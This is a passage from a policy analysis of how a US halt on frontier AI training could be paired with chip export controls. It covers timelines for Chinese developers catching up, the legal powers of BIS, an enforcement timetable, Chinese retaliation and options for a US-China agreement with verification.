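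Sacks's argument supports strict chip controls at least as well as it supports speed. If every month matters, a rule that delays China by six months is very valuable. Yet 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

The two sides differ most on what happens after a Chinese developer passes the halted level. If AI progress continues much as before, the United States could probably catch up once the halt ended, because it would have more chips and could copy Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. But AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Epoch thinks the gains from this may be noticeable but are not yet decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. If it does, a developer that passed the halted level first could use its better model to pull further ahead while American companies were still waiting. This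 is the opponents' strongest argument, and a larger stock of idle American chips does not rebut it.

### A two-year halt under three sets of controls

Suppose that the United States halts on 1 January 2027, at the capability of its best public model, and that the leading Chinese developer is then 6.5 months behind. On IFP's figures, that developer needs four times its effective compute to reach the halted level, because distillation has already closed a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one. The time it takes is

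t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The result depends on how well the controls work:

- **Strong controls.** China loses all its rented chips, which widens the gap from 4 to 6. It gets no imported or smuggled chips, so its stock grows only through domestic production, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With fewer chips for experiments and little to distil, its methods improve twofold a year.
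- **Partial controls.** China loses half its rented chips, which widens the gap to 4.8. Some licences and smuggling continue, its compute grows 1.7-fold a year and its methods improve 2.5-fold.
- **Failed controls.** China keeps its rented chips and rents idle American ones as well. Its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its methods improve threefold.

Under strong controls, for example:

ln(6) ÷ ln(1.3 × 2) = 1.79 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.9 years

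| Controls | Chinese developer passes the halted level | Months after the halt begins | Position when the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | November 2028 | 22 | Less than a month ahead |
| Partial | February 2028 | 13 | 6 months ahead |
| Failed | September 2027 | 8 | 12 months ahead |

The last column measures China's lead in months of US progress at the pre-halt pace. In this scenario, strong controls provide about 14 more months than failed ones, and a two-year halt is just barely sustainable. These figures are illustrative rather than predictive. New models arrive every few months, so the actual dates could easily shift by about three months.

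Only about five of the 22 months under strong controls come from losing rented chips. The other 17 are the time China needs to close the original 6.5-month gap now that it is progressing more slowly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward gap from a forward gap. The backward gap, which is the usual measure, is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The forward gap, which matters for a halt, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. It depends on chips and methods the follower doesn't have yet.

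Three assumptions could change the results a great deal. The most uncertain is how fast China's methods would improve under strong controls. A Chinese developer would pass the halted level after about 16 months if those methods improved threefold a year, and after about 32 months if they improved only 1.5-fold a year.

Beijing could also concentrate China's chips in the leading developer, which chip controls cannot prevent because the chips are already in the country. If that developer doubled its share of China's compute at the start of the halt, it would pass the halted level after about 14 months under strong controls, seven under partial ones and four under failed ones.

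The last assumption is that the halt freezes capability at the level of a public model. If US companies had better unreleased models and the halt froze capability at their level, China would be further behind. ChinaTalk estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead. That would add between two and a half and five months to the times in the table, if nobody stole the models.

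Each month of lead at the start of the halt therefore adds about 1.3 months to how long the halt can last if the controls fail, 1.8 if they partly work and 2.7 if they are strong. Anthropic's essay *2028* argues that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from such a lead, and nobody has shown that it is achievable. With a 12-month lead at the start, the halt would last about 23 months under partial controls and about three years under strong ones.

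This is a reason to tighten the controls well before a halt. But American companies would keep training in the meantime, so the halt would freeze AI at a more capable and perhaps more dangerous level.

All these dates also assume that the first foreign developer to pass the halted level is Chinese. If the controls covered only China, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi could keep buying new chips and rent idle American ones. One of its own researchers estimated that it was about six months behind in September. With enough money, it would be in about the same position as a Chinese developer under failed controls, and could pass the halted level after about eight months however strictly BIS treated China.

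## Putting the controls into force with a halt

The estimates of how long a halt could last assume that chip controls begin on the same day, but no US law links the two. The government would need separate legal steps to stop American developers from training and to keep chips from foreign developers. BIS could put much of the chip restriction in place within days, but a lasting halt on American training would almost certainly need Congress.

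### What export control law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code section *Authority of the President*, gives the president two powers. The first covers exports, reexports and transfers, by anyone, of items under US jurisdiction. The second covers the activities of Americans anywhere in the world, but only those related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services, a list that does not include training a commercial AI model.

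BIS therefore cannot order Mistral to stop training, but it can forbid Nvidia from sending Mistral chips without a licence and make the licence depend on what Mistral plans to train.

The act also limits the reasons for using these powers. According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. It may also use controls to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations. In either case, it must first consider the effect on the US economy and may impose controls "only to the extent necessary".

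Stopping a Chinese developer fits the military purpose fairly well. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its limits on rented compute by warning that advanced models could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That argument is harder to apply to a French company building a chatbot. The foreign policy purpose would suit a halt better, because a president could declare that preventing dangerous training everywhere was now US policy. An international agreement would be the firmest basis, since the controls would then carry out a declared obligation. The words "only to the extent necessary" are also a reason to set a high threshold, because it would be hard to argue that a halt requires every French bank to get a licence.

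| Step | Can BIS take it under current law? |
|---|---|
| Refuse or revoke licences for Chinese buyers | Yes |
| Require licences for new chips going to France | Yes, by changing its regulations |
| Restrict a change in how foreign data centres use chips they already have | It claims so, but a court might disagree |
| Stop foreign companies from renting chips in Virginia | Not clearly |
| Ban American companies from training, at home or abroad | No |

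The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might fill part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists it among the laws behind US export restrictions. The act lets a president block foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, and it was the basis for the 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers. A president could try to use it against foreign companies renting chips in Virginia, but it would be a poor basis for stopping OpenAI from training in Texas, because that threat would come from inside the country.

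Congress should therefore put both steps in one law. The law could ban training above the threshold, make preventing such training abroad an explicit purpose of export controls, and settle whether BIS may regulate rented compute.

### Letters to companies and interim rules

BIS can act faster than most agencies. The U.S. Code exempts its export control work from the usual requirements to publish a draft rule, take comments and wait before enforcing it. It also exempts this work from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court, although a company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* requires the government to notify one committee in each house of Congress before it amends the regulations, but sets no minimum notice period.

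BIS can act most quickly by sending letters to individual companies. It used letters to restrict Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and the November rule lets it use them to restrict the supply of particular chips to data centres with Chinese tenants. Nvidia, AMD and a few server makers supply most of the chips, so a dozen letters could stop most large shipments in an afternoon. BIS would soon have to issue a rule binding everyone else.

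An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS announced the November rule on the 15th, filed it for public inspection on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th, according to its press release and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even four days matter at the current rate of production. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of Nvidia's output for 2026, Nvidia makes at least 22 million a year:

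22,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 60,000 a day

Four days' output is about 240,000 chips, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in two months. Most of them would go to American buyers, but a foreign developer would need only a sixth of the chips to finish the same run within a year. BIS should therefore send the letters before it publishes anything.

### American data centres abroad

A halt that stopped training only in the United States would let American companies continue training abroad. They own or rent many chips there, and a developer could move a training run from Texas to Johor over the internet.

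The November rule would not stop an American company from training its own model abroad. Its limits on rented compute do not cover such training, and the exemption for buyers with an American parent would let the company keep adding chips in Malaysia. BIS made these exceptions because it trusted American companies not to pass chips to China, a reason that has no bearing on what the companies train.

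The halt law should apply to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, wherever it trains. BIS already uses that test to decide which companies count as Chinese. Without it, a developer could put a training run in the name of a Malaysian subsidiary and argue that the halt did not apply.

If American companies could keep training in Johor, foreign governments would have little reason to believe the United States had stopped. BIS could help prevent this by banning training above the threshold as a condition of its exemption for American buyers. Exporters already file monthly reports under that exemption, but BIS would also need reports from the operators, who know how the chips are used.

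### Which comes first

If the controls come after the halt, foreign developers have time to buy chips. If the controls come before it, they may reveal that a halt is coming. American developers would then hurry to finish their largest training runs, and foreign developers would hurry to buy chips.

The timetable below shows what would happen if a halt copied existing notice periods. It assumes Congress has passed a halt law taking effect on Monday 1 March 2027. All the periods come from the November rule except the last, which comes from the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt US limits on chipmaking equipment.

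| Date in 2027 | Step | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 February | BIS notifies the two congressional committees | No minimum |
| Friday 26 February | Letters stop large shipments by chip and server makers | None |
| Monday 1 March | The halt begins and an interim final rule takes effect | None |
| 31 March | Chips already on their way must have arrived | 30 days |
| 30 April | Public comments close | 60 days |
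| 30 May | Foreign data centres must have licences for existing tenants | 90 days |
| 29 July to 27 October | Allies adopt matching equipment controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 |

BIS could keep the comment period, because the rule would be in force while people commented. Thirty days for chips in transit would be harmless for small orders but too long for a shipment large enough to equip a training cluster. The 90 days for existing tenants should cover only serving models to users, since a developer could finish a large training run in that time.

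Allied governments would need to agree long before the halt. A 240-day negotiation ending on 1 March 2027 would have had to begin on 4 July 2026. With less time, the US government would have to ask Dutch and Japanese officials to hold back deliveries, and those officials might ask for the reason.

The main controls have to come before Congress debates the halt, because a buying rush would begin during the debate. Careful timing over one weekend would not prevent that rush.

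BIS has reasons to tighten the controls that would not reveal a planned halt. It could publish a stricter version of the November rule after comments close on 19 January 2027. Buyers would struggle to tell preparation for a halt from the tougher China policy that many in Washington already want. But Beijing couldn't tell them apart either, and would have even more reason to see the later halt as a way to hold China back.

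### Chinese retaliation

China has already shown how it might respond. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The next month China imposed broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics. Both governments then shelved their measures under a trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says they have extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

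China has a second set of controls in reserve, a suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, germanium in infrared sensors and antimony in ammunition.

Beijing's language became harsher during 2026. When the US Commerce Department closed some chip loopholes in June, China's Commerce Ministry urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In response to the November rule, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect two days later.

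On the same day, 19 November, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should manage their differences and prevent escalation. James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that Beijing had prepared for the worst but preferred to wait for Washington's next move unless it had to act.

Since the summit, Washington has put Megaspeed on the Entity List and moved closer to passing the MATCH Act. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit had told CNA that limits on chipmaking equipment were probably "a pretty big red line for China". If the bill passes before the truce expires, Beijing could respond by letting the truce lapse. Trump and Xi may be able to prevent this at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

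The controls for a halt would go further than those that led to the rare earth restrictions in 2025, so the United States should expect at least as strong a response. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) puts China's share of global rare earth supply at about 70%. According to *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* (Trivium China Podcast), the former US official Evan Medeiros has studied why China targets supplies linked to American national security and not the wider economy. He also discusses how Beijing increasingly penalises American companies for obeying US law. Beijing could therefore penalise an American company with a factory in Shenzhen for following a letter from BIS.

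A halt would reduce some of this harm, since a shortage of chipmaking materials would matter less if American companies needed fewer new training chips. The shortage would still affect the production of missiles and fighter jets, and it could hurt ASML, TSMC and other foreign companies whose cooperation the controls require. The government would need to stockpile minerals before the halt. Doing so would reveal less about its plans than tightening chip controls would, since the 2025 dispute already gave it ample reason to stockpile.

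Fear of retaliation could also lead Washington to weaken the controls itself. Rhodium Group thought in early December that the most likely outcome was a muddled policy, partly because that fear would keep Washington from committing fully. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the summit, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

### Using the controls to reach an agreement

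So far the United States has used the controls only to deny foreign developers compute. It could also use them to give those developers' governments a reason to accept a halt of their own.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down. In an earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib explained that second place is so hard to accept because, if winning the AI race brings unassailable military dominance, the loser could face annihilation in a war.

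In the scenarios for a two-year halt, strong controls cut China's final lead from about 12 months to less than one. The scenarios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a believable threat of strong controls would remove most of what Beijing could gain by refusing a deal and continuing alone. Beijing would also have to consider that American companies could then resume with far more chips.

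The threat works best before a halt. Once American companies have stopped, Beijing has half of what it would get from a mutual deal and has conceded nothing. Congress could restore some of the leverage by making the halt expire after six months unless China adopted an equivalent one. The risk would be fairly small, because even if the controls failed, a Chinese developer would need about eight months to pass the level at which American companies stopped. However, if the halt was a response to a real danger, threatening to resume training would be reckless, and Beijing might not believe the threat.

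Denial and bargaining also require different licensing policies. Denial means refusing chips indefinitely, whereas bargaining requires Washington to offer China something. Rented compute would be a better reward than chips, because Washington could withdraw it if China broke the deal. BIS could let Chinese companies rent chips abroad to run models for users as long as inspectors confirmed that China had stopped training above the threshold.

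Congress might make chip sales harder to offer. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give both houses 30 days to review, and possibly block, a licence for advanced AI chips. This would help deny chips, since it would slow approvals but not refusals, but it would also make American promises less reliable in a negotiation.

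The US and China are not close to talks on AI safety. In September, Washington proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that the Nvidia scandal has probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing sees a fight inside the US government and doesn't know whom to talk to. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

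### A worldwide pause on chips that can train

If the two countries did reach a deal, they would need to decide what to stop. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose in Mint that they stop making the chips. Their "hardwired pause" would work as follows:

1. Governments agree to end production of AI chips that can train frontier models.
2. Factories make chips that can only run approved models. One way is to build a particular model's structure and weights into the circuits, so that the chip cannot run or train a different one.
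3. As the new chips become plentiful, countries retire the old ones.

Chips of this kind already exist, but few companies want hardware that becomes obsolete when the next model appears. A pause would remove that problem. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would also allow some training chips at internationally governed sites for research that everyone could inspect.

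They argue that cheating would be hard to hide, because training well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That agrees with the earlier calculation that a run ten times the size of Grok 4's needs 400,000 H100s for a year.

Existing chips are a serious problem, as the professors recognise when they call for a thorough census. Analysts' estimates of China's chip stock in 2026 differ by up to 3.2 million H100-equivalents, eight times what someone would need to cheat, although part of the difference reflects growth during the year. Because old chips wear out slowly, countries would have to destroy them or store them where inspectors could count them.

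The proposal would need China's consent, because SMIC can make Huawei's processors without ASML's most advanced machines. Inspectors would have to work inside SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's and Samsung's. In return, China would get a ban on Nvidia making training chips for American companies, which US export controls cannot impose.

Washington could adopt part of the idea without other countries. BIS could allow exports of chips that run only one approved model while refusing exports of chips that can train models. Foreign hospitals and banks would still get American hardware and have less reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei and other Chinese companies could still make training chips, so this would not replace the wider agreement.

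### China's objections to a slowdown

Chinese officials object less to AI safety than to American companies and officials deciding what it requires. They first responded publicly to Amodei's call for a slowdown by dismissing it as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Amodei gave them grounds for suspicion by also warning in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

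Chinese officials also object to the rule's jurisdiction. Guo called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry complained that the United States was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and companies in other countries. That description is accurate, since the rule can require a Malaysian operator to get American permission before renting chips to Alibaba. BIS would answer that the chips contain American technology. But a halt would extend the same claim of jurisdiction to French and Emirati companies, and their governments might object too.

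Another objection is historical. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken years to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

China takes some of the danger seriously. CNA reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under human control. A column in Jewish World Review says that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

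### Making a safety purpose believable

Statements by American officials give their suspicion a solid basis. *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (The Wire China, 2026) describes the policy of Biden's national security adviser as staying several generations ahead of China in chips and AI. The Trump administration made similar arguments before using the controls as tools for economic deals (Fortune, 2025). Trump asked for 20% of the revenue from chips such as the H20 before settling for 15%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). A government that sells exceptions to its controls will struggle to convince others that the chips are too dangerous to export.

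The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US chip export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. That idea could apply to every country, but Washington gradually made China the main target.

A new statement of purpose would do little to change Beijing's mind, since a country trying to protect its lead could say the same thing. Only actions that such a country would avoid can be much evidence of American intentions. Stopping American training is the most important of these because it is a real sacrifice. But American companies would still have their chips, and could keep buying more while the controls held China back.

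To Beijing, export controls that take effect with a halt might look like a way to widen the American lead. Rhodium Group projects that with strict enforcement and slow growth in China's own chip production, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese companies by 2030. That projection does not assume a halt, but if American companies kept buying chips during one, they could resume training with a much larger advantage than they had when they stopped.

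Congress could address this by limiting how much training capacity American companies add during the halt. It could also set the same threshold for every country and write down in advance what would end the halt. Companies would resist the capacity limit most because they would lose their head start when training resumed, and Beijing might find the limit persuasive for the same reason.

Inspection would provide stronger evidence. Foreign inspectors, including Chinese ones, could check that the largest American data centres were not training above the threshold. They could measure how many chips worked together and for how long without seeing customers' data or a model's weights, although the method would need testing. American officials would worry about spying, but they would be asking other countries to accept similar visits.

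The two governments need not trust each other much for this to work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) expects each country to make its most important safety decisions at home and out of self-interest, but still sees value in each learning about the other's safety practices. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise proposed starting with exchanges of AI research and a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Neither step would verify a halt, but both would be easier than negotiating inspections after a halt had begun.

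BIS would also need to separate the controls it added for the halt from those it already had. If France passed an equivalent halt, BIS could remove the new licence requirement, and French companies could buy chips as they do now. China would gain much less from the same offer, because the older military controls would still block most of the chips it wants. To make joining the halt worthwhile for Beijing, Washington would have to relax some of those controls too, for example by letting Chinese companies rent more compute to serve users. Many members of Congress would oppose that even if China had stopped training.
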